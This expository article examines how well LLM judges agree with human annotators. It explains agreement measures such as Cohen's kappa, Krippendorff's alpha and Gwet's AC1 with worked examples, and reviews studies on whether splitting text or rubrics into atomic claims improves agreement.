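# LLM judges and human annotation guidelines: whether decomposing claims improves agreement with human labels

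## Judges, guidelines and how agreement is measured

An LLM judge, which some developers call an autorater, is a large language model prompted to grade or label text. It does work that people used to do by hand, such as deciding whether an answer is correct or whether a summary is faithful to the original article. In the narrow sense, "LLM-as-a-judge" refers to models that evaluate the output of other models. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) applies the term to any labeling that humans traditionally did, and this wider sense suits this subject better. Judges are quick and cheap, but many of their tasks have no answer key, so the case for trusting a judge depends on how closely its labels match those of trained human annotators.

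When an LLM judge's labels match human labels poorly, a common remedy is decomposition, which means splitting the text into small claims, or the grading standard into small yes/no checks, and judging each piece separately. Testing whether this helps takes care, because the usual measures of agreement can change even when the judging is no better or worse.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a town council voted in March to close the Elm Street library at the end of June, citing falling visitor numbers and the cost of a new roof. A language model's summary of the article includes the sentence "The council closed the Elm Street library in March to save money." Two trained annotators and an LLM judge each receive the article and the sentence and are asked whether the article supports the sentence. Annotator A answers yes, because the gist is right. Annotator B answers no, because the library was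 still open in March. The judge returns "supported".

An annotation guideline contains the written rules that human annotators follow when labeling. It usually specifies the question, the meaning of each permitted label, what evidence counts (the article alone, or general knowledge too) and how to label borderline cases, with worked examples. A rule that a wrong date makes a sentence unsupported would have settled the dispute between A and B. A rubric is the set of grading criteria, which either a person or an LLM judge can use.

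In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave three senior law students and three LLM judges the same rubric. Both groups used it to grade legal assessments that GPT-5.4 had written of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The rubric follows the four steps of the court's reasoning in such cases: whether the state interfered with the right, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. For each step, graders mark whether it is present, then score from 1 to 5 how comprehensive it is compared with the court's own assessment. A final criterion scores the conciseness of the whole assessment.

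Raters can decompose either the text or the standard they judge it by. Decomposing the text splits the library sentence into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to judge on their own, though how small is disputed. Here the claims are that the council closed the library, that the closure happened in March, and that the purpose was to save money. Decomposing the standard leaves the sentence whole and splits the question into checks of whether the names and places match the article, whether the dates match, and whether the article states the motive that the sentence gives. Holistic judging does neither and gives one verdict on the whole text. Both kinds of decomposition also need an aggregation rule to combine the answers into one verdict. Under the strictest rule, all-must-pass, the date alone makes the library sentence fail, which rules out annotator A's lenient reading. Decomposition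 can therefore change the verdict as well as how consistently raters reach it.

### Three kinds of agreement

With a hundred such sentences, a researcher can compare the annotators with each other, the judge with the annotators, or the judge with a second judge. Human–human agreement shows whether trained people following the same guideline assign the same labels. Judge–human agreement helps show whether the judge can do the annotators' job. Inter-judge agreement shows that several models give similar labels, which may be because they make the same mistakes.

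For comprehensiveness scores, Raina and colleagues found that the LLM judges agreed with one another at 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The law students agreed with one another at 0.09. Each judge's rank correlation with the students' average score was between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent with a pattern that models share, but only weakly consistent with human judgment. Agreement among the judges certainly can't substitute for agreement with humans. But the students' scores are a weak benchmark too. They cluster at 4 and 5, so their average barely distinguishes one assessment from another, which would lower even an excellent judge's correlation with it.

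High agreement of any kind is evidence of reliability, which is different from validity. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, points out that an oversimplified guideline can produce high agreement on the wrong thing. If the guideline told annotators to mark a sentence "supported" whenever every name in it appears in the article, A and B would hardly ever differ, and both would mark the library sentence "supported". Decomposition runs this risk more than holistic judging does, because raters can easily agree on a small mechanical check even when it doesn't serve the guideline's purpose.

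### Cohen's kappa, worked twice

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Two raters who both answer "supported" nearly every time will agree often even if neither has read the article, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that. Write Po for the observed share of agreement and Pe for the share that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

The agreement expected by chance is the product of the two raters' rates of "supported" plus the product of their rates of "unsupported". Kappa is the raters' agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when the raters agree less often than chance would predict.

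Suppose annotators A and B label 100 summary sentences. Both label 80 "supported" and 8 "unsupported". Only A labels another 6 "supported", and only B labels the remaining 6 "supported". Raw agreement is 88%. Each used "supported" 86 times and "unsupported" 14 times, so the agreement expected by chance, Pe, is 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.76. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.50.

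On a harder set, the same two people might agree on 44 "supported" and 44 "unsupported" labels and disagree on 12, again with 6 in each direction. Raw agreement is still 88%, but each person now uses each label half the time, so Pe is 0.50 and kappa is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76.

The difference comes from prevalence, the share of items that carry each label. It is meaningful, although the literature calls it the kappa paradox. In the first set, 20 sentences received an "unsupported" label from at least one annotator, and both annotators gave that label to only 8 of them. In the second set, both gave it to 44 of 56. The first set therefore gives much weaker evidence that A and B can recognize the same unsupported sentences.

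Real data can be far more lopsided. The law students in the court study split on whether a step occurred in only 11 of 240 cases, which Raina and colleagues give as 97% agreement. (Three raters make three pairs per case, or 720 in all, and two pairs disagree in each split case, so 22 of the 720 disagree.) Fleiss' kappa, the version for three or more raters, was only 0.14. Nearly every step was present, so chance alone would have produced about 96% agreement, leaving little room for the students to exceed it. Raina and colleagues treat the low kappa as an artifact and the agreement as strong, which seems half right. The low kappa does not show that the students were careless, but so few steps were missing that 97% agreement is little evidence of skill at spotting them. The three judges matched the human occurrence labels 96 to 98% of the time, but a program that answered "yes" for every case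 would have done about as well. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, reports a less extreme case in which all three annotators agreed on 84% of items and Fleiss' kappa was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Decomposition changes the prevalence of errors, which affects kappa. If half the sentences in a set are unsupported, and each of these contains one wrong claim out of three while the other sentences contain three correct claims, then half the sentences fail but only a sixth of the claims do. Chance agreement therefore differs between claims and whole sentences, and a difference between their kappas may be unrelated to whether splitting made the judgment easier.

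### What the other measures add

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement as α = 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it suits projects where each annotator labels only part of the data. It also handles ordered scales, counting a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

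Kendall's tau measures how similarly two raters order the same items. When there are no ties, it is the number of pairs the raters put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It suits cases where the user wants to know which of ten systems writes the best summaries. Because tau depends only on order, a judge that marks every summary one point below the annotators still has a tau of 1.

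Precision and recall treat one set of labels as the reference, usually a majority vote or a label settled by discussion, and score the judge's labels against it. If the label of interest is "unsupported", precision is the share of sentences the judge flagged that the reference also marks unsupported. Recall is the share of the reference's unsupported sentences that the judge flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Unlike kappa, precision and recall show whether the judge's errors are mostly false flags or missed sentences. Arize's *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, a practical guide from a company that sells evaluation software, gives an example with 95 passes and 5 failures. One rater finds all five failures and the other passes everything. They agree 95% of the time, but the second rater's recall on failures is zero, and so is kappa.

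Gwet's AC1 is a chance-corrected coefficient that estimates chance differently, in a way that stays steadier when one label dominates. In *Gold vs. Translation* it came to 0.88 on the labels for which Fleiss' kappa was 0.25. The two sets of 100 sentences show how far the choice of measure matters, with the second rater now standing for the judge:

| | Mostly supported | Evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
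| Both "supported" | 80 | 44 |
| Both "unsupported" | 8 | 44 |
| Splits | 6 + 6 | 6 + 6 |
| Raw agreement | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Agreement expected by chance (kappa) | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| F1 on "unsupported" | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

AC1 ranks the two sets in the opposite order from kappa. Neither coefficient is the true measure of agreement, and a reader who gets only one of them, without the label counts, cannot tell which situation produced it. Verbal scales that call 0.5 "moderate" and 0.7 "substantial" do not help much. James notes that their thresholds are not generally accepted and that scores on different measures are not always comparable.

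Small samples also make measured agreement uncertain. Arize's rule of thumb is that 100 independent items give raw agreement to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 to within 5. Estimates for rare labels are less certain. If 5% of sentences are unsupported, a test set of 200 contains about ten of them, and any estimate of recall for unsupported sentences is based on those ten.

### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

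Researchers long assumed that a machine could not agree with people more than people agree with one another. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for example, was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. If that were so, a judge that agreed with people as much as they agree with one another would have no room to improve.

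A judge can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other. If two annotators each give the right label 80% of the time, with independent errors, on a set divided evenly between two labels, they agree 68% of the time (both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4%). A judge that is always right agrees with each annotator 80% of the time, because only that annotator's errors cause disagreement.

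Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a simulation to test whether a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators labeled items by a weighted coin toss, with the weight depending on the item. The team trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 items, half from each annotator, then compared the model and both annotators on 100 new items, and repeated this process 100 times. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's kappa with them was about 0.35. The paper also cites an earlier review that found 20 real systems, across six publications, that beat the agreement between their annotators.

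These results don't show that a given LLM judge will exceed human–human agreement. The simulated model learned from the annotators' own labels, which a prompted judge normally does not. In a second set of simulations, Richie and colleagues hid from the model some of the information that annotators used, and once that information mattered enough, the model fell below human–human agreement. Model–human and human–human agreement also rose and fell together across the simulations (a correlation of 0.48), so poor human agreement is still a warning that a judge may agree poorly with humans too. Human agreement is most useful as a comparison, with judge–A, judge–B and A–B agreement computed on the same items with the same measure.

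### When a judge may replace a person

That comparison doesn't settle whether an F1 of 0.6 is good enough. There is no accepted threshold, and the answer would vary by task. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to give a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three annotators, because with two there is no consensus for the judge to match, and usually 50 to 100 items. In the library example, this means adding an annotator C and having all three people and the judge label the same sentences. The test then runs as follows.

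1. Set one annotator aside, say C. For each sentence, compute the share of the remaining annotators whose label matches the judge's, and the share whose label matches C's.
2. Credit the judge with the sentence if its share is at least as high as C's, and credit C if C's is at least as high as the judge's. A tie credits both. Averaging over all sentences gives each of them a proportion.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's proportion is significantly above C's minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the higher cost of human labor. The recommended values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
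4. Repeat with A and then B set aside, and correct the results for the fact that there are several tests.
5. Count the annotators the judge has beaten. If they make up at least half, the judge passes; with three annotators it must beat two.

Whether a judge passes depends heavily on ε, the allowance. Suppose that over 100 sentences the judge earns credit on 85 and C on 90, including 75 ties where both earn credit. C leads by 5 points, with a standard error of about 5 points. The judge beats C if ε is 0.2, because the lead is then three standard errors below the limit, but not if ε is 0.1, when the lead is only one standard error below it. In the paper's experiments, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost none did when it was below 0.05. A report that a judge "passed" therefore means little unless it gives ε.

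On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed the test with some style of prompt. But prevalence affects this test too. The SummEval dataset includes human ratings of whether summaries are consistent with their source, which is close to the library question. Annotators gave the top score of 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral-7B, a small model, did best on this aspect, even though its ratings across the whole dataset barely correlated with the human ones (0.12). It did best because it also gave mostly 5s, while the other models gave 5s only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues offer a reweighted version of the test for such cases.

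The test also requires the same annotators to label the whole set, which crowdsourced projects seldom manage. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panel stays close to alpha for the all-human panel. By default, it allows a 10% increase in disagreement. About 100 items are often enough. Because the allowance grows as human agreement falls, a judge that answers at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where that agreement is at least 0.2.

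Across 20 datasets and 18 models, several released in 2026, judges passed in 35% of judge–dataset pairs with a standard step-by-step prompt. Counting each judge's best prompt raises the figure to 47%, but gives each judge up to five attempts at the same test. Many of the failures came from small open-weight models. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. One dataset, CIFAR-10H, has known correct labels, and the test's verdicts on it closely matched accuracy: 8 of the 9 model-and-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the human annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

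The task affected agreement more than anything else, and a dataset could be hard for judges even when human annotators agreed strongly. On the Loneliness dataset, agreement among the annotators had an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of them with the best judge lowered it to 0.61.

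## Human guidelines that take a claim apart

By 2004, before LLM judges existed, researchers who graded computer-written summaries by hand were splitting them into small facts. They hoped that people who disagreed about a summary's quality would still agree about whether it mentioned a particular event. If splitting does make annotators more consistent, it also gives an LLM judge more consistent labels to match.

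A recent guideline of this kind comes from Cresta, whose software analyzes conversations between businesses and their customers. A business might ask why customers chose a certain plan, and a language model answers with one-sentence claims, each about one conversation. Annotators then decide whether the conversation supports the claim. Without a guideline, two annotators agreed at a Cohen's kappa of only 0.28. Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) write in *FECT* that annotators had different ideas of what "factual" means for a claim that interprets a conversation instead of repeating part of it. To fix this, the team wrote a guideline called "Decompose, Decouple, Detach".

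### The dentist claim, step by step

The team's main example is the claim "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage." In the conversation, the customer says the family wants to use a specific dentist, and then says of a dental plan, "Let's go ahead and make the change now." The customer doesn't say outright that the dentist is the reason for the change.

To decompose the claim, annotators break it into "customer", "chose", "plan", "specific", "dentist coverage" and "for specific dentist coverage". These units are words and phrases, some of them overlapping, so they are smaller than the atomic claims in the library example. To decouple it, annotators separate words with concrete meanings from words that interpret the conversation, because the guideline sets a different standard of evidence for each. To detach it, they check how the parts relate while ignoring whether each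 part is true. In practice this comes to four checks:

| Check | In the dentist claim | Evidence the guideline accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Words with concrete meanings | "customer", "plan", "dentist coverage" | An explicit mention or reference |
| Words that describe them | "specific" | Explicit or implied; "one particular dentist" would do |
| Words that interpret the whole conversation | "chose" | Implied; "Let's go ahead and make the change now" is enough |
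| The relation between the parts | The dentist coverage was the reason for the choice | Explicit or implied; the customer brings up the dentist, then changes plan |

A claim must pass every check, and the dentist claim passes all four. The last check catches errors that word-by-word checking would miss. If the customer had mentioned a dentist but switched plans because of a move to another state, every word in the claim would still have support in the conversation, but the claim would be false.

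Besides splitting the claim, the guideline lets annotators accept implied evidence for "chose" but not for "plan". A guideline for holistic judging could include the same rule.

### What produced each kappa

Agreement between two annotators rose from 0.28 with no guideline to 0.58 with a guideline that split claims into parts. The gain is large, but it is unclear how much of it came from the splitting, because the team did not test a second group of annotators using a holistic guideline with the same evidence rules. Practice may also have helped if the same people took part in both rounds, since the guided round came second.

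The annotators then met several times to discuss their labels. They could agree on an interpretive claim when a particular message supported it. For example, they agreed that a customer was satisfied with a health plan because the customer had answered "That's great news!" in an exchange about whether the plan covered a certain doctor. They could not agree when a claim required an assumption. One such claim was that a customer was frustrated, when the customer was "concerned" that an insurance card had not arrived. Some annotators thought concern could have led to frustration, while others saw only concern. Another claim was that a customer chose a plan for its comprehensive coverage. The customer was happy with the coverage but was also moving, which some annotators considered the more likely reason.

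Shin and colleagues removed the pairs of conversation and claim that a reasonable person could label either way, on the grounds that a benchmark needs correct answers. They removed 31 pairs because of disputes about sentiment and 53 because of disputes about relations, which left 410 pairs, 345 factual and 65 not. Agreement reached 0.82 only after the removal. The discussions may have settled some labels too, but the rules were no better than before, and annotators still had no way to decide whether a concerned customer counts as frustrated.

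Removing items can produce a gain of this size without changing any labels. Suppose two annotators had labeled all 494 pairs and disagreed on 20 of the 410 that were kept and 50 of the 84 that were removed, with each annotator choosing "factual" in half of the disagreements. Suppose also that they agreed on the other 34 removed pairs, labeling half factual and half not. Kappa would then be 0.58 over the full set and 0.82 over the 410.

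Removing the 84 disputed pairs also narrows what the dataset can measure. Cresta's claims are hard to check because they interpret conversations, and the removed pairs had the most disputed interpretations. The team later gave LLM judges the same steps, which helped some models and not others, but the scores exclude those pairs. The published conversations are also synthetic because Cresta could not release its customers' data, although the team reports a similar balance of factual and non-factual claims in real use.

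Still, the four checks let the team trace the disagreement to sentiment and causation, which they could not have done with only a "factual" or "not factual" label from each annotator.

### Facts written in advance

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study, comes closer to a controlled comparison. It measures whether the summary being graded covers the facts in a reference summary of the same text. Its Atomic Content Unit protocol splits the reference summary but not the one being graded.

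The first stage is writing the units. For each sentence of the reference, a researcher writes one unit for the main point and another for each additional fact, with just enough context to make it understandable. In the second stage, matching, three crowd workers decide whether each unit is present in the candidate. If A is the set of units and Aₛ is the subset that the workers find in candidate s, the score is

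f(s, A) = |Aₛ| / |A|

One reference summary, about a football match, says that Chelsea weren't awarded a penalty when the Arsenal goalkeeper, David Ospina, clattered into Oscar inside the box, and that Didier Drogba replaced Oscar at half-time. Its nine units include "Chelsea weren't awarded a penalty", "David Ospina is a goalkeeper" and "Oscar is Brazilian". A summary by the BRIO system contained seven of the nine, for a score of 0.78, and one by GPT-3 contained three, for 0.33. Even units this small leave room for judgment. The GPT-3 summary mentions a collision with "the opposing goalkeeper" but doesn't name Ospina, and it got no credit for "David Ospina is a goalkeeper".

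Because f rewards coverage, it favors long summaries. A normalized version of the score therefore multiplies f by e^((1 − |s|/|r|)/c) when the candidate s has more words than the reference r, where c controls the size of the penalty. The team set c to 2 for news articles, so a candidate 40% longer than the reference keeps about 82% of its score.

Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.75, both for individual units and for whole-summary scores. Liu and colleagues compare this with agreement among crowd workers in two earlier collections, which was 0.66 in RealSumm and 0.49 in SummEval. Neither comparison is much evidence about whether splitting claims improves agreement. RealSumm's annotators also matched small content units, so both protocols were decomposed. SummEval's annotators rated different summaries, and judged them against the source article rather than a reference.

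In the same paper, Liu and colleagues also asked the same pool of workers to rate whole summaries from 1 to 5, using 100 of the news articles from the main study. Alpha was 0.27 when workers rated how similar a candidate's content was to the reference, which is nearly what workers judged for each unit. The gap between this and the 0.75 for unit judgments is the best evidence in these studies that splitting helps people agree. The comparison is not well controlled, because the five-point scale differs from a yes-or-no question and the 0.75 covers two more datasets.

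The other whole-summary ratings suggest why splitting might help. Alpha was 0.22 when workers read the article and rated how well the summary captured its key points. It was 0.35 when they rated how good the summary seemed without seeing the article or the reference, so they agreed more when they couldn't tell whether the summary was accurate or complete. Both kinds of rating favored longer summaries, and their average scores correlated at 0.93 across 12 systems. In a follow-up with four workers, a worker's rating after reading the article correlated at 0.40 with that worker's own blind rating, but at only 0.19 with other workers' ratings after reading it. The answer to whether a summary mentions a penalty depends much less on personal taste.

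### Clause by clause, or the whole summary at once

Annotators checking a summary for errors can also judge it whole or in parts. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 162 papers on summaries of at least 150 words, 44 of which had people evaluate the summaries. Annotators judged the whole summary in 37 of those 44 papers and smaller pieces in only six. Only 12 of the 44 reported how well the annotators agreed.

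Krishna and colleagues then tried both methods on the same 120 summaries, some of science fiction stories (the SQuALITY dataset) and some of biomedical papers (PubMed). Half of the PubMed summaries written by models came from a setting that blocked copying of long phrases. In the whole-summary condition, three annotators rated how faithful each summary was to its source. In the fine-grained condition, the researchers cut sentences at conjunctions and punctuation into pieces that were often clauses. Three annotators marked each clause as supported or not, and a summary's score was the share they marked as supported. The measure of agreement was the standard deviation of the three annotators' scores for a summary, on a 100-point scale:

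| | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, copying blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Fine-grained annotation reduced the spread of scores on SQuALITY by almost two-thirds, so Krishna and colleagues recommend it for long summaries.

But part of the reduction is automatic, because an average of many small judgments varies less than one large judgment. Annotators who never read the story and marked each clause "supported" at random, with a probability of 80%, would agree on clauses no better than chance. Yet for a summary of 20 clauses, or roughly 200 words, the standard deviation of their scores would be only about 9 points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.09). One figure in the right-hand column is slightly higher than that, and the others are not much lower.

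The study's test of partial annotation fits this explanation. When each annotator's score used a random half of the clauses, the standard deviation rose by 30 to 40%. Halving the number of independent judgments in an average would raise it by 41%. On PubMed, with 30% of the clauses or fewer, whole-summary ratings had a smaller spread than the clause-based scores. Some of the increase in spread arises because each annotator's score used a different random set of clauses, but it suggests that the number of judgments matters as well as their size.

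The clause labels themselves are better evidence of real agreement. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 on SQuALITY and 0.53 on PubMed, well above chance. There is no matching kappa for the whole-summary ratings, so we can't tell from this study how much of the improvement remains after accounting for averaging.

The two conditions also differed in other ways. For SQuALITY, Krishna and colleagues took the whole-summary ratings from an earlier study, which used different annotators and a scale of 1 to 100. For PubMed, they hired new annotators so that having worked clause by clause would not influence the whole-summary ratings, and they used a five-point scale. If the five points are spread evenly from 0 to 100, neighboring points are 25 apart, and the standard deviation is at least 11.8 when one of the three annotators differs from the other two by a single point.

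Accuracy and agreement depended heavily on the choice of annotators. In a screening task, people judged individual clauses, some of which the researchers had altered to introduce errors. Crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 62%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.15, while freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90%, with a kappa of 0.71. Splitting claims into clauses was therefore not enough to make the crowd workers reliable. Liu and colleagues' workers came from the same platform and reached an agreement score of 0.75, but they had passed a qualification test and were looking for a stated fact in a short summary. Checking a clause against a 5,000-word story requires finding the evidence first, and almost all of the annotators whom Krishna and colleagues questioned said they had to read the whole source.

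Whole-summary ratings still ranked the systems in the same order as clause-level scores on both datasets. But clause-level scores gave narrower confidence intervals for the same number of summaries, which matters most when two systems score similarly.

### Agreement on the splitting itself

High agreement about small units doesn't show that people would choose the same units. In *LongEval*, the researchers used a rule to split the text. In the Atomic Content Unit protocol, the researchers wrote every unit themselves, which took about 150 hours. They practiced together and corrected one another's work until their approach was consistent, and then one person wrote the units for each reference. Crowd workers did not decide what counted as a fact. The *FECT* annotators did split claims themselves, but the published kappas cover only their final labels.

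Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different people would write somewhat different units. They argue that this shouldn't favor one system over another, because every candidate is checked against the same list. In early trials, several people wrote units for the same references, and agreement on matching did not change much. That supports the matching but doesn't show that the scores stayed the same. This matters beyond the original study because other researchers now use the scores as a gold standard. In *PreSumm*, for instance, Koniaev, Ernst and Cheung (2025) trained models to predict them from the source document alone.

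Researchers have measured agreement on splitting for the protocol's predecessor, the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* in 2004. Annotators compare several human summaries of the same articles and identify the content they share. In one set about the Lockerbie bombing, the accusation against two Libyans appears in all four summaries, so it becomes a unit with a weight of 4. The 1991 date of the indictment appears in three, so it gets a weight of 3. Few facts appear in every summary and many appear in only one, so the units form a pyramid when arranged by weight.

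A candidate's score is D / Max, where D is the total weight of the units it contains and Max is the highest total possible for a summary with that number of units. Suppose a pyramid has two units of weight 4 and four of weight 3. The best possible four-unit summary totals 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14, so a candidate whose units weigh 4, 3, 3 and 1 scores 11/14, or 0.79. The later protocol uses a single reference and gives every unit equal weight, so "Oscar is Brazilian" counts as much as the missing penalty.

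Nenkova and Passonneau each divided the same four summaries about Philippine Airlines into units and reached an alpha of 0.81. They had invented the method, so they were about as likely to agree as any two annotators could be. They also used a version of alpha that accounts for the relative size of units, and they standardized phrase boundaries before calculating it. In one case, one of them began a phrase at "after the ground crew union", while the other left out "after" and included an extra word at the end. The scores from their two pyramids differed by 0.03 or less for three summaries and by 0.08 for the fourth. The differences were not statistically significant, but four summaries are too few for that to mean much.

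Later studies were more demanding. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, measured agreement on five pairs of independently annotated pyramids and argued that the agreement needed depends on how people will use the data. *Formal and functional assessment of the pyramid method for summary content evaluation* (2009) tested the whole process by comparing two independent sets of pyramids and matches. Both sets produced essentially the same ranking of the summarization systems.

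Matching can be difficult even when the units are supplied. In a 2005 evaluation, untrained volunteers searched 250-word summaries for the units in finished pyramids, which contained 88 to 171 units each. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) reports alphas between 0.49 and 0.68 for six pairs of volunteers, even with partial credit when two people found the same unit a different number of times. The resulting scores agreed better, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.95 and an average difference of about 0.06, roughly the smallest difference the article treats as meaningful. Holistic judgments also agreed fairly well in the same evaluation. Two assessors rated how well each summary answered its question on a five-point scale, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.83. That figure covers 25 systems over 20 topics, so it isn't directly comparable with the correlations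 for pairs of volunteers.

When the organizers repeated the exercise in 2006, pyramid scores separated the systems more clearly. But they had also changed the guidelines, added training examples, improved the software and assigned partners to check each other's work. Under the new rules on unit size, annotators split some shared units further and merged some that appeared in only one summary. The people building the pyramids also discussed problems almost daily. Passonneau, McKeown and colleagues could only speculate, in *Applying the Pyramid Method in the 2006 Document Understanding Conference*, that better procedures and better systems had both contributed.

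Annotators can find different units and still arrive at the same score. Nenkova and colleagues point out that two units of weight 2 add up to the same total as one of weight 4. A ranking of systems averages over many such differences, but they are much more likely to change the verdict on a single claim, especially under an all-must-pass rule. If one annotator checks "specific" separately and another treats "specific dentist coverage" as a single unit, the first may fail the dentist claim over a detail that the second never considers.

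## Deciding what counts as one claim

Disputes like the one over "specific dentist coverage" also arise when a language model splits the text into claims, which is now the usual way to check long texts. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established this approach. It defines an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information, and scores a text by the share of its atomic facts that a trusted source supports.

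The team asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based Perplexity AI for biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the trusted source. InstructGPT split each sentence into facts, and human annotators revised the list. Other annotators then labeled each fact "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant". If A is the list of facts in a response y, the score is

f(y) = (number of facts in A that the source supports) / |A|

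A system's FActScore is the share of facts in a response that are supported by the knowledge source, averaged over the responses in which the system gives an answer. ChatGPT scored 58%, with about 35 facts per biography. Every fact counts equally, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong film credit. Irrelevant facts also lower the score because they stay in the denominator.

Two annotators labeled the same facts for 10% of the data. They agreed on 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from Perplexity AI. If each annotator used the three labels about as often as they occur in the whole dataset, those rates correspond to Cohen's kappas of roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. Most disagreements concerned facts with more than one reasonable reading, such as the statement that Gerhard Fischer "is an inventor", since he commercialized the metal detector but didn't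 invent it.

But both annotators worked from the same finished list, and they would probably have divided the text differently if each had made their own. When experts revised InstructGPT's lists, they split facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

### One sentence, three scores

How a sentence is divided into claims matters when annotators reject only part of it. For example, given "The council closed the Elm Street library in March to save money," annotators might accept that the council closed the library and that it wanted to save money, but reject the date.

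| Claims on the list | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The council closed the library in March; it closed the library to save money | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| The council closed the library; the closure was in March; the purpose was to save money | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| The same three, plus: the town has a council; there is a library on Elm Street | 4 of 5 | 80% |

The sentence, the article and the annotators' opinion of each detail are the same in every row. Dividing the correct details more finely raises the score, and dividing the errors more finely would lower it. The sentence fails an all-must-pass rule in all three rows, so the choice of split affects a percentage score more than a strict pass or fail.

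Repeating information also distorts the score. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that says Ronaldo won two trophies, the Campeonato Paulista and the Copa do Brasil, while playing for the club Corinthians. The paper's software can attach "played for Corinthians" to each trophy, which counts the club twice and turns three pieces of information into four units. If the club were wrong and both trophies right, the score would be 2/4 instead of 2/3.

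Their system stores a fact as a core statement plus qualifiers, such as a date or place, so they could score the same extracted facts either by counting each qualifier separately or by counting a statement and its qualifiers as one claim. On 157 ChatGPT biographies from the *FActScore* data, with a large Qwen model splitting and judging the claims, the average distance from the human score was 0.082 with separate counting and 0.092 with combined counting. However, the human scores came from lists of atomic facts, which favored separate counting.

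### What a good split requires

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." A list of claims drawn from it lacks coverage if it contains only "Babbage was a mathematician," and is unfaithful if it adds "Babbage was a dancer." If the list keeps "French mathematician" together in one claim, that claim is too large to show which word is wrong.

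A faithful split preserves what the sentence says, even when it is false. If a sentence calls Charles Babbage French, the split has to include "Charles Babbage was French", even though he was English, because the judge can't catch an error that the splitter has removed. Huang (2025) warns in *DecMetrics* that a splitter that corrects a wrong birth date will make the original text look more accurate than it is.

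Each claim should also keep its meaning when read alone, which is harder to achieve as claims get smaller. There is also no natural point at which to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It can easily be split into one claim per state, but the California claim can be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They therefore leave smallness out of their criteria.

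Definitions from 2026 still differ. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) defines an atomic claim as the smallest unit that someone can independently verify as true or false. The prompt that *PACE* (2026) uses to extract facts for a knowledge base keeps closely related details of one event together if separating them would leave weak or incomplete facts. The month of the library's closure is probably a separate claim under the first definition, but it can stay in the same claim as the closure under the second.

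Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extraction methods, including their own, Claimify, on answers from Microsoft Copilot. All four used the same GPT-4o model:

| Method | Claims | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

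DnD covered the most detail, but about one in nine of its claims didn't follow from the text. VeriScore made very few such mistakes but missed almost half of the verifiable details. GPT-4o also produced the measurements in the last two columns, though the researchers checked samples by hand and mostly agreed with them.

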